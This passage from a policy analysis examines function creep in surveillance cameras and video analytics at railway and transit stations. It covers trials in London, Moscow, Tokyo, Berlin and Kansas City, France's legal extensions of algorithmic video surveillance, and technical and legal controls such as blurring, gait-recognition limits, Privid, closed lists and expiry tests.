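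The transport police delete the facial template immediately but keep the ordinary video from the same cameras for up to 31 days. Their impact assessment says that the deleted data cannot have any other use. This is true of the template, but the video still shows people's faces, and an officer could make a new template from it. The trial policy does not cover retrospective facial recognition, which is the use of facial recognition on recorded images. The force's web page has a heading for it, followed by the words "Documents to follow".

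This may never happen on any scale, and the police may need the video to investigate complaints about the trial. But a passenger who reads that images of people not on the watchlist are deleted "immediately and permanently" would not expect a month of footage to remain.

### A trial that started before the law

The United Kingdom has no law specifically about police use of facial recognition. Forces rely on common law powers and on human rights, equality and data protection law. The government's consultation on a legal framework opened in December 2025 and closed on 12 February 2026, the day after the cameras went live at London Bridge.

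The Home Office said it wanted new laws so that all forces could use facial recognition "with greater confidence and more often". The consultation was therefore mainly about how, rather than whether, the police should use it. Wilding notes that every permanent biometrics commissioner since 2013 has called for stronger regulation.

In late September, parliamentarians were still calling for legislation. The Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy said the government should pause use of the technology until it had put safeguards in law, according to the Rossiyskaya Gazeta summary. The framework was still a proposal when the trial moved to underground stations.

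In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The transport police wrote their watchlist rules with that judgment in mind. In January 2026 the High Court heard a challenge to the Metropolitan Police from Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch and Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped near London Bridge in 2024 after a false match. Their lawyer argued that police may use the cameras in most of London's public space.

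Under Koops's definition, the station trial is a poor example of function creep, because the police presented it as something new, published a policy and put up signs. The trouble is that the police made the decisions themselves. Superintendents authorise deployments, and a police board chaired by the force's head of intelligence approves changes to the policy. People who would accept surveillance for purposes fixed by law could not accept this arrangement, because the police fixed the purposes. In the EU, the AI Act would ban much of this use unless national law authorised one of its exceptions.

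The extension is closer to function creep. The police had promised a full assessment after the six-month trial, but they moved into the Underground without first publishing one. They said they wanted to see how the technology performed in a different environment. That is a reasonable aim for a trial, but almost any result could justify an extension on those grounds, since good results would support wider use and poor ones would support trying somewhere else.

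In an Opinium poll of Londoners reported by Jaffer, 70% supported some police use of facial recognition, but 72% wanted the public to have a say in how it is used. Two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people, and 62% were concerned about how images would be stored. A face verification company commissioned the poll, so its wording calls for caution. The answers are still compatible, since people can support a police power and want parliament to define it.

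The prediction about software has better support outside the railway. Wilding reports that Hammersmith and Fulham Council in west London has approved facial recognition for parts of its existing camera network, so nobody there needs to bring in a camera column or mark out a zone. The council approved the change openly, so it expands the system but is not a clear case of function creep.

### Moscow and Tokyo: who counts as wanted

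Moscow began adding facial recognition to the city's own camera network in 2017, and the metro followed. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of this online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

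In Glukhin v Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Russian law did not require the police to record facial recognition searches, so the court had no record of one. It accepted that the police had used the technology, because it was otherwise hard to explain how they had identified him so quickly and the government had not clearly denied using it. The court did not rule out facial recognition for fighting crime, but it held that live use needs the highest level of justification. It found no such justification for using it against Glukhin, a peaceful protester who endangered nobody.

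Function creep describes Moscow better than London, because Moscow added facial recognition to existing cameras and the police then used it against someone very different from a dangerous criminal. The police widened the group of people they thought worth finding, but the system did not grow out of an alarm for falls or people on the tracks.

In July 2021, shortly before the Tokyo Olympics, the Japanese railway company JR East began using facial recognition in its security cameras. It planned to detect wanted suspects, people behaving suspiciously, and certain people who had been released from prison after serious crimes against the company or its passengers. Most people did not learn of the plan to detect former prisoners until September, when the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper reported it. JR East quickly dropped that group, saying that society had not yet reached a consensus, but kept the other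 two.

JR East's plan put a behaviour category and an identity category in the same security programme, the combination opponents fear. The released prisoners had served their sentences, so including them would have made a past conviction a reason for surveillance whenever they took a train. Criticism stopped that part of the plan within days of its becoming widely known, and could not have done so without news coverage.

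### Berlin and Kansas City: before and after safety cameras

At Berlin's Südkreuz station, facial recognition came before event detection. From August 2017 to July 2018, the German federal police tested three facial recognition products there on about 300 volunteers. Passengers could avoid the marked test area. According to the official results, the average detection rate was above 80% and the false alert rate was below 0.1%.

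If 90,000 people a day used the station, a false alert rate of 0.1% would produce 90 false alerts a day. If ten wanted people also passed through, the software would correctly flag about eight, so more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. The London software, by contrast, made one mistake in half a million faces, so objections that rest mainly on false alerts are much weaker than they were in 2018.

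In January 2020 the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, removed facial recognition from a planned police law, and the federal police did not adopt it at the time. By then, the police and the railway company Deutsche Bahn had begun testing software at the same station to detect events such as people lying on the ground and abandoned luggage. This is the reverse of the order expected under function creep, in which event detection would come first and facial recognition would follow.

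Kansas City, Missouri, is closer to the prediction. McMurray (2026) reports in *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* that the city's transit agency plans to fit buses with cameras that compare passengers with lists of banned riders, missing people and people sought by the police. Tyler Means, a senior official at the agency, presented this as an upgrade: "We've always had cameras on our buses." He expected privacy concerns to "smooth over" once people found that the buses felt no different.

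Here a supporter of the cameras makes the same prediction about passengers as the opponents do. The French survey is consistent with that prediction, since most respondents accepted AI cameras even if the cameras recognised people. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the Kansas City watchlist might be narrow today but was likely to expand. The supplier's history shows how easily such a product spreads to new settings. The company began by alerting nursing homes when residents left the building, then sold the technology to prisons and schools.

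The agency says it will not keep facial data without a match, although it may archive the ordinary video for up to five years. Missouri refused to help pay for the plan because of the facial recognition, and the cameras were not ready for the football World Cup in June. The city planned to send up to 40 more officers to stops and transit centres instead, which suggests it had a less intrusive option for at least some of the work. By then the agency was talking about as many as 30 buses rather than nine.

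| Case | Link to existing safety cameras | How openly it was decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| London stations, 2026 | None: separate cameras and software | Police announced it, without a specific law | Extended after no correct matches |
| Moscow metro | Added to the city's camera network | City announced the cameras, but the law set few limits on their use | Police used it against a peaceful protester |
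| JR East, 2021 | Part of a wider security camera programme | Released prisoners became widely known through the press | Dropped that group and kept the others |
| Berlin Südkreuz, 2017–18 | None: event detection came later | Public test with volunteers | Not adopted at the time |
| Kansas City buses, 2026 | Presented as an upgrade to bus cameras | Debated before launch | Delayed, with plans for more buses |

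Across these five places, identifying people was a separate decision, usually disclosed, and no alarm for falls or track intrusions turned into facial recognition. The list of people to look for was easier to change quietly, as happened in Tokyo, and London's rules leave room for its list to grow. Banning facial recognition in a track-safety system would therefore address only part of the problem, because the police can bring their own cameras and list.

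These cases cannot show how often event detection leads to identification, because they are known only through a scandal, a lawsuit or a public argument. A metro that had used track alarms for ten years without scanning a face would not attract such attention, and neither would an operator that had switched on face matching without telling anyone. To measure the risk, researchers would need to take all the stations that installed event detection in a given year, count how many had facial recognition five years later, and compare them with similar stations that had only ordinary cameras. If 10 out of 100 stations in each group had added facial recognition, event detection was probably not the reason.

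## How France's temporary authorisation was extended and widened

France's parliament set the limits on event-detection software in Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics, whereas London's police wrote most of their own rules for facial recognition in stations. Article 10 originally permitted the software until 31 March 2025. Parliament has since extended the permission to the end of 2030 and allowed the software in places where no public event is happening, but it has kept the ban on facial recognition.

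### What the 2023 law allowed

Like the operators, the government argued that staff could not watch every camera live. In 2020 the Paris police had access to 3,762 cameras of their own and 37,800 belonging to others, according to the French Constitutional Council's commentary on its own ruling, *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). Software could report an abandoned bag near an Olympic venue before a patrol or a camera operator found it.

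Article 10 allowed the software to be used only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. It covered the venue, its surroundings and the public transport serving it, so a station qualified only if it served such an event. The prefect, the government's local representative, had to authorise each use, for up to a month at a time.

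The software could report only situations defined in advance. It could not use facial recognition or any other biometric identification, and people had to remain in control of it. The government had to give parliament an evaluation by the end of 2024.

Parliament let the government set the list of situations by decree, but required it to consult CNIL first. The decree of August 2023 named eight situations, which the government could change without going back to parliament.

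### Why the Constitutional Council accepted it

More than sixty deputies asked the Council, which checks laws against the constitution, to strike down Article 10. They objected that the trial would last more than six months beyond the Games and cover unrelated events. They thought parliament itself should have defined the situations the software was meant to detect. They also argued that the software could not detect some of these situations without using biometric data, whatever the law said.

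The Council upheld the article in decision 2023-850 DC. It accepted that preventing threats to public order could justify the software, but held that the law needed safeguards because automated analysis extracts so much more information from images. It found these safeguards in the software's restriction to events at risk, the short authorisations for which prefects had to give reasons, the ban on biometric identification and the requirement for human control. The law said that a prefect could end an authorisation when the reasons for it no longer applied, and the Council added the condition that the prefect must do so immediately.

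In 2021 the Council struck down rules on police drones, partly because officers could have used them for any offence, however minor. Parliament had also set no limit on the area the drones could film or, for the national police, on how long they could be used. Article 10 had a narrower purpose and a clear time limit, so loosening either would weaken the case for accepting it.

### A failed extension and a gap in the law

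Deputies tried to extend the trial before it expired. In *Amendement n° 211 (Rect)*, Pauget (2025), a conservative deputy, proposed moving the end date to 31 December 2027 through a clause added to a transport security bill. Pauget said the software had proved relevant for some uses, but parliament needed a longer trial before considering whether to make it permanent. The Assemblée nationale adopted the amendment in February 2025.

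The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025, in decision 2025-878 DC. An amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and the Council found that the extension had none, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the Council. The ruling concerned procedure, so parliament could still pass the same extension in a more suitable bill.

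The permission lapsed on 31 March, and deputies were still proposing amendments to its replacement in December, so for at least eight months operators had no legal basis under Article 10 for running the software. An expiry date can therefore interrupt a system even when the government and most deputies want to keep it.

### Renewal through the Winter Games law

The replacement, part of a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, extended the trial to the end of 2027. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale's law committee said that operators had too little time to prepare the software for the Paris Games, and that France would repeat the mistake if it did not plan ahead. The speaker also pointed out that the new dates did not cover the 2030 Games. The bill could therefore justify more testing before the Games, but not using the software during them.

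In *Amendement n° CL52*, Coulomme, Abomangoli and colleagues (2025) proposed instead to ban the software on public security cameras everywhere. The deputies, from the left-wing party La France insoumise, argued that no safeguard could contain it and that police and towns had started using such software years before the 2023 law. The committee rejected the ban, which made no exception for an alarm that detects people on the tracks.

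### What the RIPOST law changed

On 12 February 2026, about ten weeks after the attempted ban, the government sent its next security bill to the Conseil d'État for an opinion. The bill became the law known as RIPOST, which also deals with illegal raves, dangerous motorbike stunts and the sale of nitrous oxide.

The upper house debated the video article on 20 May, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026). The Assemblée's law committee then removed the article, but the government restored it through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which deputies adopted in July. Socialist deputies tried and failed to keep 2027 as the end date.

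The text that went to the final vote, published by the Assemblée nationale (2026), differs considerably from the 2023 law.

| | 2023 law | Text adopted by deputies in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Securing public events exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people | Preventing terrorism or serious harm to people |
| Public events | Sporting, recreational or cultural | Any exposed event |
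| Other places | None, apart from the surroundings and transport serving an event | Exposed buildings and places open to the public, on a list set by the interior minister |
| Length of authorisation for events | One month, renewable | The same |
| Length of authorisation for listed places | Not applicable | Up to three months, renewable, for an exceptional risk; as long as the camera permit for a permanent risk |
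| Who receives alerts | Certain police, emergency and transport services | "Competent security services" |
| End of the trial | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Evaluation due | 2024 | 2030 |

The government's statement that the extension "strictly" kept the original purposes is true only of the two risks, terrorism and serious harm to people. In 2023, those risks determined the events at which the software could be used. Preventing them is now a purpose in itself, with or without an event.

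The government's examples were an international summit for the new events and a tourist site for the new places. Summits often attract protests, so the software could analyse pictures of nearby demonstrators even if its purpose was to detect an attack.

The new category of places matters most for railways. Under the 2023 law, the operator of a large Paris station could analyse its camera footage while the station served a concert, but had to stop afterwards. Under the new text, if the minister lists the station and the risk there is exceptional, the prefect can authorise the analysis without an event, for up to three months at a time. Running the software from January 2027 to the end of 2030 would therefore take at least 16 authorisations.

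If the risk is permanent, the text adopted by deputies lets the software run for as long as the camera permit lasts, normally five years in France. One authorisation could then cover the rest of the trial. La Quadrature du Net's account of the law after the Constitutional Council's ruling mentions only the three-month limit, so the longer permission may not have survived. The group still concludes that repeated renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent.

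The minister's list was still unknown when La Quadrature wrote in September 2026. The group fears that the list could affect every town in France, because the authorities have already interpreted the risks broadly enough to cover Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. The fear may be exaggerated, since a concert can be a realistic target for terrorists. But if an ordinary concert or football match counts as "particularly exposed", a busy station probably does too.

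Deputies passed the whole law on 21 July by 351 votes to 179, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral 2e séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The article on video, now Article 50, remained in the law.

The Council did reject some vague provisions. According to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme* (2026), it objected that rules letting police officers use pseudonyms did not define their scope precisely enough. By 19 August the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, had asked for a new draft. The government had also kept pursuing the camera extension after its defeat in the Council in 2025.

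The Council's reasons from 2023 fit Article 50 less well than they fit the original trial, because authorisations for listed places do not require a public event and can last longer. However, the new text is stricter in one respect, as it requires the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it no longer apply, which puts much of the Council's 2023 condition into the law.

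### What did not expand

The new text keeps the ban on facial recognition and other biometric identification, even though 76% of respondents in the evaluation committee's survey supported AI that could recognise people. Parliament could have relaxed the ban when it reopened the law, so this is good evidence that a renewal does not have to bring identification closer.

The same law kept the limit on identification by station cameras but made it easier to identify drivers. According to La Quadrature, it extended the storage of number-plate data to a year and allowed the intelligence services to analyse vehicles' journeys with algorithms.

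RIPOST also did not add to the eight situations, which it still leaves to a decree. According to Coulomme and colleagues, the head of the interior ministry's directorate for security companies wanted to "regain flexibility" over permitted uses through decrees. Decrees need no vote, so the government could use them to remove functions that failed, such as fire detection, or to add new ones.

The law still did not cover shops. Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, wanted to authorise software that analyses customers' movements to detect theft. The amendment on shops copied Article 10's safeguards, including human control and the ban on facial recognition. A joint committee of both houses dropped the amendment when it agreed the final text of RIPOST.

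Parliament therefore kept ordinary theft outside Article 10's purpose, at least for now. The Assemblée nationale has passed a separate bill for a trial in shops, although La Quadrature says it has made little progress since. The amendment also shows how one authorisation can help to justify another, because its supporters could borrow safeguards for shops that the Constitutional Council had already accepted for public events.

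### What SNCF and RATP have asked for

According to the official evaluation, SNCF's video operators and RATP's staff wanted software that could search for people and follow them. Coulomme and colleagues quote La Quadrature as saying that SNCF and RATP themselves had asked for it, which is a stronger claim than the evaluation supports. The employees' suggestions show what daily users of the software would find helpful, but they are not a request to parliament by either company.

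The 2026 law includes neither function. Article 10 limits the software to reporting predetermined situations that may present or reveal a serious risk, and the presence of a man in a red coat on platform 4 is not in itself such a situation. An operator might argue that following someone by their coat is not biometric and so falls outside the ban, but this limit would still apply. Searching for a chosen person would therefore probably require a new law, even if the software never examined a face.

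La Quadrature also said that Pauget, who had proposed the failed extension in 2025, had raised the idea of recognising activists' banners. A banner does not normally threaten anybody's safety, so the law's purpose should rule this out too. The government could get around this limit more easily if it described the function as detecting dangerous crowds and used banners as one of the signs.

### Longer testing or small steps?

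The government's main argument for the extension is that the first trial was too short and narrow to show whether the software works. Using the software at permanent sites would let operators compare its performance in different seasons, at different times of day and with ordinary staffing.

The idea of wider testing came partly from the Senate. Amendment 907 credits the Senate report by Dumont and de La Gontrie, a conservative and a Socialist. Their recommendation makes it harder to dismiss the addition of new places as a pretext. More varied tests could also show that some functions don't work, as the first trial did for fall detection.

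The timing weakens this argument. The government was preparing the 2026 extension before the renewed trial could have produced much evidence. It then moved the deadline for the next evaluation from 2027 to 2030, the trial's final year. If the government mainly wanted to learn from more varied tests, it could have kept the earlier deadline and used the results to decide whether to continue the trial.

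Nuñez also told deputies that the software was an "indispensable" tool whose trial should be longer and broader. If the government already considers it indispensable, it has answered the question the trial is supposed to settle. The minister may have been making a political speech, but the remark supports deputies who doubt that ministers would accept a negative result.

Pouria Amirshahi, a Green deputy, said that adding more events, buildings and places turned the experiment into a lasting part of ordinary law. La Quadrature sees the same pattern as a strategy of small steps. The dates fit this reading, since a permission that first ran for less than two years will now end five years and nine months after its original expiry date, if nobody extends it again.

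The Conseil d'État, the French government's legal adviser, gives some support to the concern in its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026). It warned that governments often cite exceptional threats to justify restrictions on freedom, then make the restrictions permanent or extend them "par étapes" (in stages) to other threats. It asked the government to review such measures as a whole, since their combined effect matters too. The warning was about police powers in general, not station cameras specifically.

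Both sides cited the opinion in the July debate. Nuñez said the Conseil d'État had recognised the bill's balance between security and freedom. Émeline K/Bidi, a left-wing deputy, cited its warning about measures that become permanent, and added that this happened without assessment or debate. That claim is not in the warning, and France had published an unusually detailed assessment of the cameras. A better criticism is that parliament widened the trial despite mixed results.

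The word "strategy" is harder to justify, because the expansion met repeated setbacks. The Constitutional Council blocked the first extension, the permission lapsed for months, a committee removed the 2026 article and parliament dropped the shops amendment. Successive governments could have produced the same sequence without a long-term plan, by reacting to each deadline and major event, though the result for passengers is much the same either way.

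The government's supporters can also say that elected representatives voted each time. This is an important difference from London, where internal groups at TfL approved the change from counting fare evaders to pursuing them. French opponents knew about each proposal and could publish objections or ask the Constitutional Council to intervene. La Quadrature therefore goes too far if it means that small steps prevented any real public debate.

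But the votes were an imprecise judgement of the software. In July, deputies voted separately on restoring the article, but the final vote covered the entire law. The debate on the evening of the final vote lasted an hour and three-quarters and covered topics as varied as raves and drug fines. The only amendments at that stage were four corrections to other articles.

Paul Molac, speaking for a small centrist group, criticised "the umpteenth extension" of algorithmic video surveillance for making the technology commonplace. Most of the group would still vote for the law because they supported other measures in it, such as action against illegal raves. The 351 votes for the law therefore don't show that every deputy who backed it wanted the software used in more places.

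### Can open legislation be function creep?

Extending the end date is not by itself function creep in Koops's sense, because the software does the same job for longer. The extension may still be unwise, and opponents can reasonably object to calling a trial of more than seven years temporary.

The addition of new places is a more serious candidate for function creep. Monitoring a station because it is always at risk is arguably a different kind of activity from securing a concert, which ends. Opponents can argue that the government hid this change by calling the scheme an "experiment" and its purposes "strictly" unchanged. Koops's definition depends on whether anyone properly acknowledged the change, and a government that insists nothing important has changed has not acknowledged it.

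Even so, the change was visible. The bill named the new places, the government explained why it wanted them, and opponents told the chamber that the software would become permanent. Parliament then made a decision of roughly the same legal weight as the original authorisation. "Legislated expansion" describes this better than "function creep", even if parliament chose badly.

The decisions that Article 50 leaves to ministers carry a greater risk of function creep. The interior minister can add stations to the list by order, and the government can issue a decree adding a situation such as loitering after consulting CNIL. Neither requires a vote in parliament. A minister could list one station after a bomb threat and fifty more over the next three years without parliament ever debating whether French stations should have permanent behaviour analysis.

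## Controls proposed to keep systems to their purpose

A French minister can add stations to a list without a vote, and TfL's managers could stop blurring some passengers' faces without asking anyone outside TfL. Engineers have tried to prevent such changes by designing systems that cannot supply the data a new use would need. Campaigners, legislators and researchers have proposed giving someone outside the operator the power to block them.

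### Blurring faces

Software can recognise people by their clothes, build, hair and walk as well as by their faces. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this weakens face blurring and similar disguises. They treated each of 50 short clips as one person and disguised the people in the later part of each clip. Recognition software then tried to match the disguised people with undisguised pictures from the earlier part.

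| Disguise | Matched by body and clothes | Matched by face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| Artificial face | 97.5% | 22.4% |
| Whole person blurred | 78.7% | 68.2% |
| Whole person replaced by an artificial one | 24.5% | 4.9% |
| Whole person covered in grey | 6.1% | 4.1% |

Changing people's faces in the images made facial recognition much harder but did not stop software that recognises people by their bodies. Covering people in grey worked best, but other software could then find only 8% of them, so an operator could hardly use such images to detect a fall.

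The people in these clips wore the same clothes throughout, which made matching easier. In footage that museum visitors recorded with camera glasses, the software matched only 29.4% of people, even without a disguise. The result from the first clips is still a reason for concern at stations, because passengers walk from the gates to the platform in a few minutes without changing clothes.

Blurring also fails whenever the software misses someone. *Privid* (2021), a paper on private video analysis, describes a standard detector that missed 76% of the people on a busy city street. Newer detectors are better, but one unblurred frame can be enough to identify a person.

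### Stick figures and gait

Stick figures leave out faces and clothes but keep the body's proportions and the way it moves. Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte had chosen them partly for privacy. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) at the same university tested how much the figures reveal, using depth-camera recordings of 40 people. Given only the positions of 25 joints, software identified the right person in 75.4% of clips, compared with 2.5% for a random guess.

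The researchers then built a program that moves the stick figures' joints, by about 21 centimetres on average, to hide a person's identity but not their actions. Recognition software trained on unaltered figures identified the person in only about 10% of clips. But when the researchers retrained such software on the altered figures, as a determined attacker would, the best version identified the person in 49.3%.

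The alterations also make it harder to recognise actions. Software trained on unaltered stick figures recognised 37% of actions in altered ones. Retraining raised this to 83.9%, still below the 89.1% the software achieved with unaltered figures. An operator that wanted this protection would have to retrain its fall detector and might miss a few more falls.

Other researchers have tested gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, in conditions closer to those in a station. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on recordings of 4,000 people from 39 surveillance cameras. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used only the changing pose of the body and hands, not body shape.

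| Recordings | What the software used | Right person found |
|---|---|---|
| 39 surveillance cameras | Joints only | 38.1% |
| 39 surveillance cameras | Outline of the body | 74.4% |
| 39 surveillance cameras | Outline, joints and body parts | 85.6% |
| 1,050 people outdoors | Pose of body and hands | 67.8% |
| The same 1,050 people, with software trained on other recordings | Pose of body and hands | 13.7% |
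| A harder set of recordings | Pose of body and hands | 10.9% |

The lower figures matter as much as the higher ones because somebody trying to identify passengers would often have no training data from that station, and would then do much worse than the best laboratory results. Darkness also makes identification harder. One leading method that uses outlines found the right person 77.4% of the time overall in the outdoor recordings, but only 27.3% of the time at night.

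A stick figure reveals much less than a clear picture, but it is not anonymous. It protects a stranger in a crowd of thousands better than a commuter who passes the same gate at 7:15 every weekday, because far fewer people fit the commuter's pattern.

Replacing people in video with artificial ones does not fully prevent matching by gait either, because the artificial person has to move like the real one for the video to remain useful. In *StablePrivacy* (2026), replacement reduced successful gait matching from 24.7% to 13.0%.

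### Settings that an operator can reverse

Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe a blurring feature sold by Milestone Systems, a video software company. Users can adjust the blur's strength or switch it off, and the original video remains accessible. This setting may stop a curious employee from looking at faces, but not a manager who has decided the company needs them.

An operator has to delete information to set a limit that it cannot later reverse. A processor inside the camera can analyse each frame, send a message such as "person on track 2, 14:02:10" and delete the picture. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues describe an earlier system, REVAMP²T, that destroyed images immediately after processing them, so even people with direct access could not retrieve them.

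Deletion protects only pictures already taken, because the operator could later install an update that keeps new ones. One safeguard would be a camera that accepts only software signed with a digital key held by an outside body. That body would have to approve urgent security fixes quickly, or the cameras would be open to hackers. If the equipment never captures faces, as with a camera pointing straight down, an update cannot make it keep them.

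Staff also need to see something before they respond to an alert, so the camera could release one still picture of the track. But most stations will also keep ordinary recordings to investigate crimes and accidents. If the Willesden Green software had reported the exact time of each fare evasion, inspectors could have found the person's face in those recordings, even if the software had never stored a picture. An hourly total would have been much harder to use this way. How much detail the camera sends therefore matters as much as where the analysis happens.

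### Privid: hiding individuals in a total

Privid leaves the video unaltered and protects people's privacy in the answers drawn from it. In its example scenario, a city owns the cameras and does not fully trust an analyst, such as a transport planner. The analyst supplies a program but never sees the video.

Suppose the analyst wants to know how many passengers enter a station in a day.

1. The camera's owner estimates how long and how often anyone is in view. Here, nobody appears for more than 60 seconds at a time or more than twice a day.
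2. Privid cuts the video into chunks of, say, 10 seconds.
3. The analyst's program processes each chunk separately, without any memory of the others. It returns a table with one row for each person who has just come into view, up to a limit of ten rows.
4. Privid adds up the rows from all the chunks.
5. It adds random noise to the total and gives the analyst only the result.

The noise has to be large enough to hide whether any one passenger was there. A 60-second appearance can span at most seven chunks, because it may begin partway through one, so two appearances can span at most 14. Privid is designed to run analysts' programs that may be untrustworthy, so it sets the noise as if one passenger could change all ten rows in each of these chunks, or 140 rows in total.

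It divides this number by a privacy budget, written ε, to set the scale of the noise. With a budget of 1, the noise would change the total by 140 on average, which is 0.7% of a count of 20,000 passengers.

The designers tested Privid on 12 hours of video from each of three places, and on taxi journey records that they used to simulate a city's camera network. Its answers were 79% to 99% as accurate as those of the same analysis without privacy protection. The lowest figure was for counting people who walked in one direction across a university campus. Some of the error came from cutting up the video, not from the noise.

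#### Why this does not work for a fall

An alert about a fall has to reveal that something happened to one person, and Privid hides that information. With a privacy budget of 1, any answer, including that nothing has happened, is at most about 2.7 times as likely when a particular person is in the video as when they are not.

Under Privid's guarantee, a fall alarm that missed only 5% of falls would give a false alarm in at least 86% of checks on an empty platform. A larger privacy budget would reduce the false alarms, but only by revealing more about the person. *Privid* acknowledges this limit and describes finding a particular individual as directly at odds with privacy.

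Someone who lay on the platform for much longer than the assumed 60 seconds would gradually lose this protection, so the system could eventually detect them more reliably, but this would be far too slow for a person on the tracks. Overcrowding suits this method better in principle because it concerns a group, but staff need the answer within seconds, and noise of 140 would obscure a crowd of 50.

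Regular passengers have weaker protection over longer periods. If a commuter appears twice a day for five days, the guarantee that hides whether they appeared at all that week is based on a privacy budget of 5 instead of 1. Each question uses up some of the budget for the footage it covers, and Privid rejects further questions about that footage once the budget runs out.

Privid would have suited the original plan to count fare evaders at Willesden Green. TfL could have had monthly totals that didn't reveal who the people were. But Privid protects people from the analyst on the assumption that the video's owner can be trusted, and TfL was both analyst and owner. Someone other than TfL would have had to control the video to prevent the second phase. Privid would have been of little use in France, where the software was meant to prompt an immediate response.

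One of its simpler features would suit a track alarm better. The camera's owner can black out fixed parts of the picture before any program processes it. In one test, the designers masked everything except a traffic light and measured how long it stayed red. They didn't need to add noise because no people were visible. A railway could mask most of the platform and leave the track visible. Masking would not depend on software finding every passenger, although people close to the edge might still appear in front of the rails.

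### Closed lists and bans on a single use

A law or contract can list everything the software may do and forbid everything else. France's decree limits the software to eight kinds of event. When parliament extended the trial, this list did not grow, but the number of places where the software could run increased.

An operator could put a similar list in its contract with the supplier. The supplier would then need an amendment before it could add a function, and under EU procurement rules a substantial change to a public contract may require a new tender. But a new function that costs nothing may not count as substantial, in which case the operator and supplier could agree to it between themselves. Buying only one function may also be poor value if suppliers sell several together.

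Fare evasion was on TfL's list of events from the beginning, so a list of events alone would not have prevented the change in London. The list would also have needed to specify what the software could produce for each event and who could receive it, for example "fare evasion: hourly totals, without pictures, for planning".

A 2024 New York State law bans the MTA from using biometric technology to enforce fares, but does not cover other uses of the technology or other methods of fare enforcement. The law also forbids the MTA to arrange for others to use it for this purpose, so the MTA cannot avoid the ban by hiring a contractor. Only the state legislature can change the law.

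New York's provision would not have stopped TfL from identifying fare evaders, because TfL relied on staff rather than facial recognition to recognise them. Stopping this would have required a ban on using the alerts to identify individual evaders by any method. The provision also leaves other uses of facial recognition to other laws. It would have added nothing in France, where the trial already had a broader ban on biometric identification.

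### Approval by people outside the operator

Many American cities and counties have adopted surveillance ordinances since 2016, with support from the American Civil Liberties Union. Before an agency uses a new surveillance technology, it normally has to publish a proposed policy and an assessment of the likely effects, and elected representatives vote on them in public. The agency then reports regularly on how it has used the technology.

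BART, the rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, adopted its own surveillance ordinance in 2018. Its directors are elected, so local passengers can vote against a director who approves a system they dislike. London's mayor appoints the board of Transport for London, so passengers there have less direct influence over it.

A rule like BART's would have required a public decision before the Willesden Green trial. Such ordinances usually cover new uses of existing equipment, so TfL would probably have needed another decision before the second phase. TfL might well have won both votes, because many paying passengers resent fare evaders, but opponents could have made their case before TfL unblurred anyone's face. In France, parliament already votes on the law, so a similar rule would matter mainly for decisions left to ministers, such as adding a station.

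The main objection is that elected bodies can remove these limits too. San Francisco passed a strict ordinance in 2019, but in March 2024 its voters approved Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for approval. That was an open decision by the public, not function creep. It also lets police build up to a year of successful examples before the city's elected supervisors consider the policy, which makes it harder for them to refuse.

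Elected bodies can also use their control of spending. In Lawrence (2026), *Cities have power over surveillance technology*, a former police chief recommends that local governments worried about number-plate readers start by tracing how they are funded. For railways, control of spending would work best when an operator needs new funds for a system, and would be much less effective against a free software update.

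An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recommends two European examples. Helsinki has a public register of its algorithms that explains what each one does and what data it uses. Barcelona has a council of outside experts that assesses high-stakes algorithms before the city uses them.

A register would have changed the outcome in London only if TfL had been required to update it before each new use. TfL's entry in London's existing register was dated five months after the trial ended. Barcelona's council might have been more effective, because it reviews systems in advance and has rejected fully automated decisions altogether.

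A ban on fully automated decisions would protect passengers from an automatic accusation of fare evasion, but it could also rule out the fastest way to stop a train. A study of Stockholm's track alarms suggested signalling the driver directly while an officer checks the picture. Experts reviewing these systems would need to treat track alarms differently from fare accusations.

### Expiry dates with a pass mark

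An expiry date forces a new decision but does not establish what results would justify continuing. France set a date and commissioned an evaluation without first agreeing what would count as failure. Supporters could then cite mixed results as a reason to extend the trial, and opponents as a reason to end it.

A law could set a separate pass mark for each function. For example, it could require a track alarm to detect at least 95% of the people who enter the track area. Staff could test this by walking into the track area of a closed station. Detecting all of 59 entries would be good evidence that the software meets the requirement, because software with a detection rate below 95% would do so less than 5% of the time. The operator could repeat the test at night. It would also have to meet a limit on false alerts, since software that raised an alarm every minute could otherwise pass.

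Such tests would take a few nights and cost much less than a trial lasting several years. Researchers would still need to compare stations over time to find out whether the alerts save lives.

In France, this control would probably have ended the functions for detecting fires and falls in 2025, while alerts for people in forbidden areas might have continued. In London, the second phase would have failed a target for catching persistent fare evaders, because TfL built no case against any of them. TfL instead wanted to take the technology further.

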